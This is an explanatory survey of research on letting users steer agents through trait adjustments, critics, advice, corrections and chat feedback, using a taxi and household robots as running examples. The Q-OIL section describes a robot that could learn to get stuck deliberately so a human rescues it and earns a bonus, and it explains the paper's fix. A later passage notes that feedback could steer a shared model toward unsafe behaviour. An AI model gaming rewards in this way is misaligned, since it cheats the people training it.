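A taxi with "speed" and "bends" on its list could let the passenger turn each one up or down, as well as asking about them. Many people who couldn't write a formula for a pleasant ride can still say "softer" or "keep further back". Guan and colleagues argue in *Relative Behavioral Attributes* that many real wishes are neither fully explicit nor purely tacit. The owner of a household humanoid can't define a natural walk, but may want the robot to take smaller, softer steps at night while people sleep. A model could learn the natural walk from recorded behaviour, and the owner would then adjust only the size and softness of the steps.

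A relative behavioural attribute is a named trait that one clip of behaviour can show more strongly than another. Some traits, such as step size, are visible in a single frame, while others, such as softness, only appear over several. The company that builds the robot normally teaches the system these traits in advance, and any number of users can then adjust them.

### How "more" and "less" change the behaviour

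Guan and colleagues propose two methods. Their global method begins with a model that scores how strongly a clip shows each trait. The builder supplies clips and orders them by a trait, such as softness, rather than by preference. The model learns from these orderings through the Bradley-Terry formula. A clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments.

A reward model then takes a target strength for every trait as an input. Let v be the list of targets, and v(A) and v(B) the scores of clips A and B. The reward model learns to give A the higher total reward if

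distance from v(A) to v < distance from v(B) to v − ξ

where ξ is a small margin that leaves out near-ties. Suppose the target is 6 for softness and 3 for step size. Clip A scores 5 and 3, which is a distance of 1, and clip B scores 6 and 6, which is a distance of 3, so A should earn more. This stage needs no further human labels. The program draws three clips at random, treats the scores of one as the target, and works out which of the other two is closer.

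When a user arrives, the agent shows a clip, and the user either accepts it or asks for more or less of a trait. The system finds the strength the user wants by binary search. It starts with the range between the lowest and highest scores among the recorded clips, shows the behaviour at the midpoint, and discards half of the range after each answer. For example, if the gentleness of a taxi's steering runs from 0 to 16 and the passenger wants 11, the system shows the behaviour at 8, 12, 10 and then 11, though the passenger never sees these numbers.

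| Range still possible | Gentleness shown | Passenger's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 8 | More |
| 8 to 16 | 12 | Less |
| 8 to 12 | 10 | More |
| 10 to 12 | 11 | Accepts |

A scale twice as long would take only one more answer.

The local method does not use scores. Its reward model takes the clip just shown, the trait and the direction, and gives the highest reward to the smallest noticeable change in that trait that leaves the others unchanged. The builder supplies training pairs of clips that differ in just this way. The program contrasts the second clip of each pair with random clips, which may change too much, too little or the wrong trait. If the smallest noticeable change in gentleness is 1 and the taxi's first clip is at 3, the passenger has to say "more" eight times to reach 11.

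The local method can in principle handle any number of traits, because its reward model considers one at a time. The global method needs a fixed list, since each new trait lengthens the list of targets. But the local method is harder for the builder, who must carefully select pairs of clips that differ by one small step, while a ranking can use any varied set. People can also disagree about which changes are noticeable.

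### The test with simulated users

Guan and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated domains with nine traits in total. They drew 20 target behaviours per domain, none of which appeared in the recorded data, and allowed up to 500 feedback signals for each. A trial succeeded if the behaviour's measured traits came close enough to the target, with a tolerance that divided each trait's range into roughly five to ten bands. The teacher was a program, which for the walking robot judged softness by how fast the feet moved and landed.

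The table gives the share of targets that each method reached and the average number of signals in successful trials.

| Domain and traits | Global method | Local method | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-changing car: sharpness of steering, distance to the car behind | 95%, 4.0 signals | 70%, 7.1 signals | 100%, 162 signals |
| Robot arm: speed, unsteadiness | 100%, 2.8 signals | 70%, 12.2 signals | 60%, 160 signals |
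| Snake: width of bends, compression, speed | 85%, 4.2 signals | 55%, 6.5 signals | 5%, no average given |
| Walking robot: step size, softness | 100%, 3.8 signals | 95%, 5.5 signals | 100%, 85 signals |

In other versions, the models received each trait's name as a phrase instead of its position on a list. With these names, the global version reached 80% to 100% of targets and the local version reached 60% to 90%. The global version used as few as 2.5 signals on average for the arm.

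Success meant getting the behaviour that a user had asked for, regardless of environment reward. The averages leave out failed trials, which makes the trait methods look slightly better than they were. Comparisons reached every target for the car and the walking robot, but neither trait method did so in both domains. A user who would rather answer 162 questions than risk not getting the behaviour he wants might reasonably choose comparisons for the car.

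Both trait methods failed more often when the target was near one end of a scale. In one trial with the walking robot, the global method raised its target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps did not lengthen and the search stalled. Guan and colleagues traced such failures to the reward model, which has to learn a different ordering of clips for every possible target. This is much harder than scoring the clips, and the scores stayed accurate at the extremes. The local method sometimes returned the clip unchanged, for instance when the user wanted softer movement from a robot that was taking very long steps.

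Finer control was harder for every method. With five to ten times as many bands, the global method reached 55% to 80% of targets, the local method 25% to 45%, and comparisons 5% to 35%. When the global method succeeded, it needed about seven or eight signals.

A binary search also can't recover from a mistaken answer. If the passenger accidentally says "more" when the taxi shows a gentleness of 12, the search discards everything below 12, including the 11 he wants. Every later clip will then be too gentle, however often he says "less". A program that reads the strengths from a simulator doesn't make this mistake, but a person judging a ride by feel probably would. The system could correct this by widening the range again after several answers in the same direction, though this would take a few more signals.

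### Where the saving comes from

A response of "more" or "less" carries one bit of information, the same as a choice between two clips. Saying which of two traits should change adds at most one more bit, which can't explain a twenty- to sixty-fold difference in the number of feedback signals.

Comparisons would be just as quick if the taxi already had a scale for gentleness. Suppose it shows clips at 4 and 12. A passenger who wants 11 picks the clip at 12 because it is closer, which rules out everything below 8. Clips at 10 and 14 then rule out everything above 12, and clips at 9 and 11 rule out everything below 10. After three choices, the range is 10 to 12, the same as in the binary search.

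The search is fast because the scale limits the number of options. If each of two traits has at most ten bands, there are at most 100 combinations, and seven well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one. Most of the 85 to 162 comparisons probably went into finding out what the user was judging. Guan and colleagues gave the comparison method access to the same recorded behaviour and also tried reusing its earlier reward models, but they didn't report a version that chose its clips by trait scores. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of letting users name a trait from the benefit of having labels for it beforehand. Naming still has practical advantages, because the user watches one clip per answer instead of two and can see from the list what he can change.

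The scale comes from the builder's labels. To learn two traits, the global method needed around 200 labelled clips and the orderings among them, and the local method around 200 pairs. How many users it takes to repay this work depends on how many answers each of them saves:

users needed = builder's labels ÷ answers saved per user

In the three domains where an average is available for the comparison method, the global method needed between 81 (the walking robot) and 158 (the car) fewer answers per user. If each of the 200 clips takes the builder as much effort as one answer takes a user, the effort saved exceeds the builder's effort by the second or third user.

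That is probably too generous, because the builder has to order the clips. Fully ordering 200 clips by comparing two at a time takes about 1,250 judgements even with perfect planning, or 2,500 for two traits. By that count, it takes between 16 and 31 users to save as much work as the builder puts in. The builder's work could be less, since the model can learn from a partial ordering, and a simulator can measure traits such as speed without anybody watching. It could also be more, because neither estimate includes the work of recording the clips.

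The two kinds of label also differ in how widely they apply and who can provide them. Most people would agree on the answer to "Which clip has the larger steps?", and that answer stays useful for every later user, whereas "Which clip do you prefer?" concerns only one person. A company can pay staff to answer the builder's question, while the passenger has to answer his during a taxi ride. It may therefore be worth spending an hour of the builder's time to save the passenger five minutes, although an error in the builder's scale affects every passenger.

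For a taxi company with thousands of customers, labelling a trait once for everyone saves work under any of these estimates, but not for a user who needs a trait that nobody else will use. Guan and colleagues allow that such a user might have to supply the labels himself, and ordering 200 clips would be more work than the 85 to 162 comparisons it replaced. In a 2023 summary, they named the builder's labelling as the part of the work they most wanted to reduce.

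The count of signals also leaves out the computation required. For the comparison method, Guan and colleagues sampled a large set of clips from the policies that had produced the data and showed the one with the highest learned reward, rather than retraining the agent after each answer. The trait methods presumably worked the same way, since the comparison would otherwise have been unfair. A taxi could do this too if it had a large stock of driving styles. Otherwise, it would need retraining after each answer, as under Eureka's procedure.

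### People judging the traits

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue in *AlignDiff* that this retraining gives users a poor experience whenever their wishes change. They also object that the reward model scores one moment at a time, although a trait such as stride belongs to a whole stretch of movement. They train a diffusion model, which produces a plan by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model takes as input the target strengths and which traits the user cares about. A new setting changes the next plan without further training, although producing each plan is slow.

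Crowd workers supplied this system's labels, 4,000 for each of three simulated robots. They compared pairs of three-second clips and marked which showed more speed, a longer stride or a more human way of moving. If each user saved as many answers as in the earlier experiment, it would take between 25 and 50 users to save 4,000 answers, the number of labels collected for one robot. Fewer labels might be enough. When a program supplied the labels for a hopping robot, cutting them from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered the system's score for matching the requested traits by only 1%, though cutting them to 500 lowered it by 16%.

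To test the result, Dong and colleagues set one trait at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and asked 424 people to sort the three shuffled videos. People sorted 85% of AlignDiff's sets correctly, against 25% for the comparison system closest to Guan's and 17% expected from random guessing. AlignDiff's figure fell to 74% when a program supplied the training labels instead of people, which supports using human labels even for traits that a simulator can measure. Human labels matter more for "humanness", which no script could measure and which people sorted correctly 83% of the time.

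These results show that people can see the difference when a system turns a trait up. But the evaluators didn't choose the settings, so the study doesn't show how many signals a person needs to reach a behaviour they have in mind. In one demonstration that came closer to testing this, a human instructor adjusted a walking robot's speed, stride and torso height as it moved, and got it across gaps and past obstacles that were not in its training. The robot succeeded if it completed the course, whether or not the instructor liked how it walked.

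### Wishes that no trait covers

The passenger with the coffee could use the lane-changing car's traits to ask for gentler steering, and the simulated results suggest that a few signals would be enough. But if hard braking spilled his coffee, adjusting the steering or the distance to the car behind wouldn't help, and he might turn both up and down for some time before he realised this. Comparisons avoid this problem because a passenger can prefer the ride with softer braking even if nobody has named braking as a trait.

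A trait setting also applies until somebody changes it, whereas the passenger wants a gentle ride only while he is drinking. This is less of a problem if the taxi stores the gentle setting after the first search, because he can then switch to it when he buys a coffee and switch back when he has finished. He has to remember to do so, but the taxi doesn't need to detect when he is drinking.

Guan and colleagues tested whether a network could discover traits without labels. They trained one to compress recorded clips into a few internal numbers, hoping each would correspond to a trait. The network grouped clips that looked alike, but it missed subtle differences that mattered and did not put the clips in a meaningful order. They concluded that labels were necessary. Entering traits as phrases might someday let a user ask for "gentler" when the builder had only trained the system on "softer",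 but the experiments used phrases only as another way to identify traits the system had already learned.

Another approach is to build the reward itself out of readable concepts, as Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) did in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. Their reward model judges answers written by language models. It first scores an answer on ten concepts, such as helpfulness, honesty and readability, and then adds up the scores:

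reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

Each c is the score on one concept, and each w is a weight that depends on the question. Anyone can see which concepts contributed to an answer's reward. To limit labelling, the program requests only the concept labels expected to reduce its uncertainty most. If it can already predict with confidence which of two answers is more readable but not which is more honest, it requests a label for honesty.

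The model learned the concepts faster with this selective labelling than with random labelling, but it predicted which answer was preferred about equally well under both schemes, so the gain was only in readability. The concept labels came from GPT-4o, a language model, so the ten scores may not match what people mean by the words. Laguna and colleagues also chose the ten concepts themselves, so a wish outside the list would be no easier to express than with Guan's traits.

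A weighted sum is less suited to requests for a specific level of a trait. If gentleness has a positive weight, more gentleness always adds reward, and the only limit is the reward lost on other traits, such as speed. A passenger who wants a gentleness of 11 would have to find weights that make 11 the best trade-off. Guan's reward model lets the passenger set the target to 11 directly.

### Models that watch the behaviour and criticise it

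Someone still has to think of the traits. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined whether a vision-language model could help by watching a robot that had reached its goal and identifying faults in how it did so. One robot hands scissors to a person with the points towards them. Another forces a cabinet door in a way that could damage the hinge. Faults like these suggest traits that the builder may not have considered, such as the force used on doors.

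The benchmark had 175 videos of 51 household tasks, most of them filmed by people using a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. GPT-4V, a leading model when tested in January 2024, received up to 30 frames of each video and listed any undesirable behaviour. People then checked whether the events in its criticisms had occurred, told it which had not, and let it revise the list.

| Measure | GPT-4V alone | After people checked the events |
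|---|---|---|
| Known faults that it found | 69% | 63% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 62% | 98% |
| Good videos in which it found no fault | 6% | 98% |

On its own, the model criticised almost everything, usually for events that had not happened. Its difficulty seemed to be in recognising what happened in the videos, not in judging what people object to. When GPT-4 was given a person's description of each video, it located the fault in 110 of 114 cases, although the descriptions had already picked out the important events. The 98% figures are a best case for an automatic system because they depend on human checkers, who would have to watch every video.

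Guan and colleagues also connected the critic to a real robot in five household scenarios. The critic caught various faults, but the robot could not always use the feedback to correct them. In one scenario, the critic reported that sauce had dripped onto the counter as the robot moved a spoon from a jar to a bowl. The robot took a different path and the sauce dripped again, because the feedback did not mention letting the spoon drain first.

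Models have improved considerably since January 2024, but tests from 2026 suggest that general-purpose models are still weak at judging fine visual detail. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave models two frames from a robot's attempts at a task and asked which showed more progress. Fine detail matters here because a gripper only a millimetre out of place can ruin an attempt. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time across eight simulated tasks, barely above chance. A much smaller model that Sudhakar and colleagues had trained on the robot's own successes and failures was right 93.6% of the time. The test measured progress on a task, so it is weak evidence of how well either model would judge softness or a natural gait. Training a critic for style would also be harder, since it would need style labels rather than a simple record of success or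 failure.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to judge style. In the experiments, the request is a short description such as "walk forward with a trot gait", and nobody labels traits beforehand. A language model writes and revises the rewards, as in Eureka, but a critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also watches videos of each trained policy and describes its faults. One typical fault is a four-legged robot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones. The system keeps every attempt in a branching record, so it can return to an earlier reward when a later change makes the behaviour worse.

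People preferred ROOT's behaviour to that of earlier reward-writing methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. A video-language model also rated it higher, averaging 4.14 out of 5 against 3.56, but such a model had also guided the search. The ratings did not always agree with measurements from the simulator. For a requested sideways crab-crawl, ROOT's result was rated 4.44 and a rival's 2.72. But ROOT's gait was only 48% accurate when measured by foot contact with the ground, compared with 65% for the rival, though the rival's figure varied widely between runs.

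ROOT needs computing time instead of the builder's labels. Sadikoglu and colleagues trained every candidate policy from scratch, for between 20 million and 98 million simulated steps, and each request needed several candidates. A manufacturer could use this to add a new gait to a robot's repertoire, but it would be too slow for a passenger to use during a ride. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) proposes a quicker method for simple movements. A conventional planner produces many different paths to the same goal, and a vision-language model picks the one that best fits the user's description, such as a smooth path or one that keeps away from a certain object. The user could ask for a trait that nobody had labelled and get it without any training, provided one of the planned paths had it and the model could recognise it.

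## The view that agents should learn to follow instructions

If none of the planned paths suits the user, they have to tell the robot what to do. An instruction specifies the next action, so the agent doesn't have to find a good one by trying bad ones.

Suppose an agent has to learn a 12-step route through a maze, with four possible directions at each step. If it moves at random, it will take that route about once in 17 million attempts. If a trainer labels every move and the agent goes back after each "bad" label, it tries 2.5 directions per step on average, so it needs about 30 labels to learn the route. Twelve instructions would get it through on the first attempt, and four might be enough if the trainer can name corners to head for. For the taxi with twenty combinations of steering and speed, finding the right one takes an average of 10.5 labels but only one instruction.

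However, the trainer has to know what the agent should do, which requires more knowledge than judging what it did. Najar and Chetouani describe two kinds of advice that require less of the trainer. The trainer can narrow the choice to a few actions instead of naming one, or give a high-level instruction, which names a goal and leaves the individual actions to the agent. "Slow down" is a high-level instruction, but it works only if the taxi has already learned what the words refer to.

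### How advice distillation works

In advice distillation, the method of Watkins and colleagues, the agent learns to follow advice before it uses advice to learn new tasks. They call the setting a coaching-augmented Markov decision process. It adds a set of coaching functions to the usual states, actions and rewards, and each function supplies one form of advice, either at every step or occasionally. Training produces two policies:

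q(a | s, τ, c), which chooses an action a given the state s, the task τ and the advice c

π(a | s, τ), which chooses without advice

The aim is a good π. The coach may help during training but not in the final test.

Training begins with a grounding phase, in which q learns what the advice refers to. q takes the advice as input, along with the agent's position and the layout of the maze. When the coach says "go left", the agent earns a reward for going left as well as for reaching the goal. Because one correct step earns this reward, the agent learns to follow the advice much sooner than it could learn to solve a whole maze.

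Advice such as "go to the point two squares left and one square up" is harder to ground, because the agent must get several moves right. The coach can use the simple advice to teach it. He steers the agent with "left, left, up", and the program records every state and action but replaces the directions with the waypoint. A new version of q then learns to imitate the recorded actions when its input is the waypoint. (In the maze experiments themselves, agents could learn relative waypoints directly from reward, so these served to teach the other forms.)

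In the improvement phase, the agent faces an unfamiliar maze with the 12-step route. The coach gives four waypoints, q follows them, and the agent reaches the goal. The program keeps the states and actions from this run but discards the waypoints. It then trains π to maximise

average of log π(a | s, τ) over the recorded steps

which means making the recorded actions as probable as possible without any advice. One run covers only a few squares, so the coach guides the agent through more runs from other starting points. For the test, the agent starts in the maze alone, and π has to find the way without a coach.

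The coach can also give the advice after the run, which spares him from watching live. An untrained π wanders through the maze, and the coach then adds waypoints at several points in the recording. For each recorded state, q supplies the action for following the waypoint, and π learns to imitate those actions. This resembles DAgger, except that the coach gives only waypoints, not individual actions. The process has to be repeated as π improves and reaches new states. With a scripted coach, a program that computes the advice, this method worked at least as well as live advice in two of the three test domains but worse in BabyAI.

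### What the twentyfold saving measures

In Point Maze, the agent is a point moving through a two-dimensional maze. Ant replaces the point with a simulated four-legged robot. BabyAI is a grid of rooms with tasks such as putting a green ball next to a key of the same colour. For the results in this table, scripted coaches gave all the advice, and success meant completing the task without help.

| Domain | Forms of advice | Result |
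|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | Exact direction, compass direction, waypoint, relative waypoint | Success of 96–97% with relative waypoints in two mazes; 84–98% with exact directions and 20–34% with compass directions in three |
| Ant | The same four | Learned two smaller mazes with far less supervision than reinforcement learning; did poorly in the largest, where the agent usually failed even with advice |
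| BabyAI | Next action, relative waypoint, a sentence such as "Open the blue door" | High-level advice usually needed the least supervision, but in one task it was no better than naming each action or demonstrating |

The percentages for Point Maze come from an earlier version of the code. The form of the advice mattered even when the information was the same. The agent could compute a relative waypoint by subtracting its own position from the waypoint, but it learned far more easily when the program did the subtraction.

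Watkins and colleagues report that their method needs twenty times less human supervision than reinforcement learning. They measured this in "advice units", counting each waypoint, demonstrated action or reward as one unit. Across four test mazes in Point Maze, relative waypoints needed less than a twentieth of the units that reinforcement learning needed with a reward at every step, and an eighth of the units that demonstrations needed. Both figures include the units used for grounding. In their introduction, Watkins and colleagues apply the twentyfold reduction to all three domains, but this comparison covers only Point Maze.

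The count treats each reward as if a person had supplied it. A program usually calculates rewards, so a person who has already written that program may save no time by giving waypoints instead. The comparison with demonstrations is a better measure of human effort, though a waypoint may take longer to give than a keypress. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also found that reinforcement learning reached near-perfect success in the Ant mazes after a million units, while their own method levelled off at a lower success rate. Advice distillation is therefore most useful when supervision is scarce and the agent will learn enough tasks to justify the effort of grounding. Four mazes were enough in Point Maze, but Ant might take many more than the three they tested.

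After a scripted coach had taught agents to follow advice, researchers at Berkeley coached them in thirty-minute sessions. In BabyAI, they clicked on waypoints to help an agent open a locked door, which it had never encountered in training. The resulting policies were slightly less successful on average, and more variable, than policies trained on thirty minutes of demonstrations. Several coaches found the clicking interface awkward, while the arrow keys used for demonstrations were familiar. In Ant, where people couldn't demonstrate the task, their coaching worked as well as a program that supplied 3,000 more units of reward. These comparisons had only two or three samples per condition, so the evidence for the large savings comes from scripted coaches. None of these tests involved a coach whose personal wishes differed from what the task rewarded.

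Grounding can fail in the same way as learning from labels. If a door is always in front of the agent when the coach says "open the door", the agent may learn to respond to the door and ignore the words.

### Using one piece of advice many times

Many interactive methods apply an instruction to the current state and then discard it. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) points out that this takes more of the user's time. Newtonian Action Advice keeps applying an instruction for a few steps, much as an object keeps moving after a push. But a passenger who tells a self-driving taxi to slow down at a junction would presumably want it to slow down at the next junction too. Storing the instruction with the exact state doesn't help much when the state is a camera image, because the same image almost never recurs.

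In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) let the agent reuse advice by sorting similar states into groups and applying advice given in one state to its whole group. This improved performance in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and navigating a robot, without requiring more interactions from the trainer. But the groups can be very coarse. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) note that the method distinguished only four groups, although the robot's camera image consisted of 12,288 numbers.

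Liang and Cruz replace the groups with an encoder, a neural network that turns the last 16 states into a vector. To train it, they let a teacher program that has already mastered the task act in the environment, and the network learns to predict the teacher's actions. Situations that call for similar actions then get similar vectors. Whenever the advisor names an action, the agent takes it and stores it with the current vector. Later, when there is no advice, the agent compares its current vector z with each stored vector zᵢ:

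similarity = (z · zᵢ) / (‖z‖ ‖zᵢ‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The threshold was 0.95 for the pole on a cart, which admits vectors up to about 18 degrees apart, and 0.995 for a pendulum with continuous controls, or about 6 degrees. The agent takes up to five similar memories and combines their actions, by majority vote if there are a few fixed actions and by averaging if the controls are continuous. If the remembered actions disagree too much, it uses none of them. The probability of reusing advice starts at 80% and declines, so the agent gradually relies more on its own policy.

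The table gives the average number of times that agents reused advice. LSTM and Mamba are two network designs for processing sequences.

| Method | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant with some velocities hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact states | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Encoder (LSTM) | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Encoder (Mamba) | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

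Reusing advice more often doesn't necessarily improve learning. In Ant, the older method reused advice most often because it had only two groups, so almost any state matched one of them. The encoder agents reused less advice but improved faster early in training. The encoder brought early gains in average task reward, the measure of success, in all four environments.

Later in training, old advice could do harm, especially where the method averaged actions. Suppose a taxi has stored three cases in which it passed a cyclist by steering 0.2 to the left and two in which it steered 0.2 to the right. The average is 0.04 to the left, which points the taxi almost straight at the cyclist. The limit of 0.5 on disagreement that Liang and Cruz used would not prevent this, because the actions differ by at most 0.4. The method also repeats the advisor's mistakes. When the simulated advisor was right only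 90% of the time, both the encoder agents and those trained with the other interactive methods performed worse.

The advisor in these tests was a program that gave advice at half of all steps. A more serious problem for personal wishes is that the encoder needs a teacher that has already mastered the behaviour. An ordinary taxi policy drives the same way whether or not the passenger has a cup, so an encoder can learn to predict its actions without representing the cup in its vectors. If one passenger then asked the taxi to slow down, it could do so for every passenger in similar traffic.

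### Correcting robots while they train

In several recent robot studies, people have given advice, often by briefly taking control when the robot goes wrong. A takeover overrides the robot's action and shows it another. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight people did this while simulated robot arms learned three tasks. The participants usually stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, and a single bad action was a poor predictor of a takeover.

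Their corrections were also worse than both the demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained policy. In some cases the person's solution probably differed from the final policy's, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. An agent that copies every correction would then mix two incompatible plans.

Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion to explore. It adds a bonus to the reward for each corrected step, but this creates a new difficulty. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. If a robot gets stuck and someone takes over, the bonus raises the value of being stuck by 0.5, and the value of the action that got it stuck by 0.45. The robot could learn to get stuck so that somebody will rescue it. To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two estimates of the Q-values, one of which never includes the bonus. The other, which guides the policy, learns from

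task reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(next state, next action)

The future value comes from the estimate without the bonus, so the bonus can't spread to earlier actions. As people step in less often, corrected steps make up a smaller share of the training data and the bonus has less influence.

Four people then tested Q-OIL against five other methods on two simulated tasks, where it learned best and needed the fewest interventions. On a real robot arm, with one person making the corrections, success rates were 10–50% higher than with the other methods, and the person had to intervene almost 30% less. The same approach improved a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a language command into robot movements. The improved model poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30% for the next best method. In all these tests,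 success meant completing the task.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combines corrections with much more of the robot's own practice. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network to estimate how far each state is from completing the task, and labels every recorded action as better or worse than expected based on these estimates. The robot's model learns from all the recordings with these labels as an input, and can then generate the better kind of action. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of successes in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Expert operators made the corrections, which took effect only when the company retrained the model, so a customer could not have changed the robot's behaviour on the spot.

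Corrections of humanoid robots vary even more in quality, because controlling the whole body remotely is difficult, so *ROVE* (2026) treats them as a mixture of good and bad data. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, object more broadly that somebody has to watch the robot constantly, so fatigue and cost limit how long and how widely people can train robots this way. They propose a system that works without a person. That suits a robot with a fixed task but gives the user no way to ask for something else.

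### Learning from users' replies

Users of language models often correct them, usually without intending to train anything. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than a million ChatGPT conversations, with messages classified by a language model. About 27% of user messages repeated or refined a request and gave some feedback on the answer, while only about 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages contained such a correction.

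Jin and colleagues have a model rewrite the answer that the user complained about, then train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training also includes a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations. Ten people compared the trained model with the original model on sampled conversations and preferred the trained one in 73% of cases.

Training on raw replies, though, raised the score in an automated test of user satisfaction by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points when the replies were filtered for quality. Jin and colleagues count feedback that departs from common expectations as a kind of noise, so a filter that removes it might also remove sincere but unusual wishes.

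Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't need a rewritten answer. Their method shows the model the user's next message and recalculates how probable each word of its original answer would have been. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If a user asks for "yes" or "no" and the model replies "Yes, water is wet", the user may complain that he wanted one word. The training signal for each token is

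log (probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Suppose "water" had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.05 after it. The signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely in this context. If the probability of "yes" stays the same, its signal is zero. An unrelated reply, such as a question about arithmetic, changes the probabilities very little, so it has almost no effect on training.

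This training brought modest gains when used on 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. For a model with eight billion parameters, the win rate on one test of answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations it reached 50.7%, and results on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. The evaluation measured benchmark performance and did not test whether the model suited each user.

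The model adapted to individual simulated users, one of whom preferred short, casual answers for beginners. Another language model judged the adapted model's summaries better than the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in over 95% after 200. The coffee drinker needs this kind of test because it measures fit with one user's wishes. But a simulated user always notices what it dislikes and has no reason to stop giving feedback.

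### Obeying an instruction or absorbing it

In advice distillation, the policy q follows instructions as they are given, while the policy π has absorbed the advice and acts without being told. A taxi using q can slow down when the passenger asks and return to normal afterwards. Watkins and colleagues treat q as a step towards π, but the passenger would probably rather keep q, because he could not ask a taxi using π to hurry if he were late for a train.

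An instruction can also keep working without further training. If the taxi can already follow "slow down whenever I am drinking coffee", it can store the sentence and read it on every ride. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave one model a full description of the simulated user's preferences in its prompt. The model they trained matched and sometimes outperformed this one, but only after many exchanges. Users who can state what they want therefore get most of the benefit immediately by writing it down.

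Training is more useful for preferences that users reveal in their corrections but wouldn't think to write down. It can also teach a model to make better use of stored preferences. In automated tests by Jin and colleagues, adding a persona to the prompt raised the untrained model's personalisation score from 38.2% to 39.8%. For the model trained on rewrites, the score rose from 54.6% to 62.5%, though it followed the immediate request slightly less well. *VLRLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. It trains a robot to learn from a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards. The robot then adapts during use while its parameters stay fixed, but it adapts to rewards rather than to anything a user says.

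A spoken instruction takes the passenger only a few words and costs the company almost nothing, but he has to repeat it each time. Training the agent to act without being told spares him the repetition, but the company has to pay for the training and should test the changed policy before it drives anyone. This would be a waste for a passenger who buys coffee twice a year. It makes more sense for a habit that many passengers share.

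Mistakes are also easier to undo when the agent only follows instructions. If the passenger says "slow down" by accident, he can correct it in the next sentence, whereas a policy that has learned the error needs new training. Retraining can work. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour too, but only after the user had objected to the old behaviour all over again.

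The greatest difference is the effect on other users. An instruction normally affects only the ride during which a user gives it, whereas a change to a shared policy affects everyone. In a sample of 5,000 users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred full ones. If a shared model becomes briefer because some users complained, it gets worse for about half of the rest. Personas avoid much of this conflict because the model can learn from everyone how to respond to a stored preference while keeping each person's preferences separate. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

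Without such a separation, one user's advice could also be dangerous to others. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. If a fleet of taxis all learned from their passengers this way, a passenger who kept complaining about speed limits could change how the taxis drive everyone else.

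## Whether richer advice repays the effort people put into it

A spoken sentence, a marked picture or a request for "gentler" tells the taxi more than a press of a button does, but it usually takes the passenger longer to give. Most experiments ignore this because they count signals. When Guan and colleagues found that about four requests for "more" or "less" could do the work of 162 comparisons, each request and each comparison counted as one signal, however long it took. A better unit is improvement per minute of a person's time:

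improvement per minute = signals per minute × [p × gain − (1 − p) × loss]

Here p is the share of signals that are right, the gain is how much a right signal improves the behaviour, and the loss is how much a wrong one worsens it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger can either just press "good" or "bad", or also mark what he was judging.

| | Button only | Button and a marked reason |
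|---|---|---|
| Time per signal | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Signals per minute | 30 | 5 |
| Share that are right | 80% | 90% |
| Gain if right, loss if wrong | 1 point | 4 points |
| Improvement per signal | 0.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Improvement per minute | 18 points | 16 points |

Per signal, a passenger's reason is worth more than five times as much as a button press alone. Per minute, pressing the button is worth more, unless the passenger can give a reason in less than about 10.7 seconds.

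The time the user spends watching should also count. If he has to watch ten seconds of replay before every signal, pressing the button gains 3 points a minute and giving a reason gains 8.7. Richer advice is therefore most worthwhile when people spend most of their time watching, because saying more then adds little to the total time.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) plots performance against minutes of feedback, calculated by multiplying the number of queries by the measured average time for each type. Preference comparisons took longer to answer than sparse labels, but after 20 minutes of feedback the methods that used comparisons performed considerably better. Comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety, which the paper measured by a "grass rate". After 40 minutes, only the method that added justifications did noticeably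 better on that measure. Both types of feedback were worth the extra time, though comparisons improved performance and justifications improved safety.

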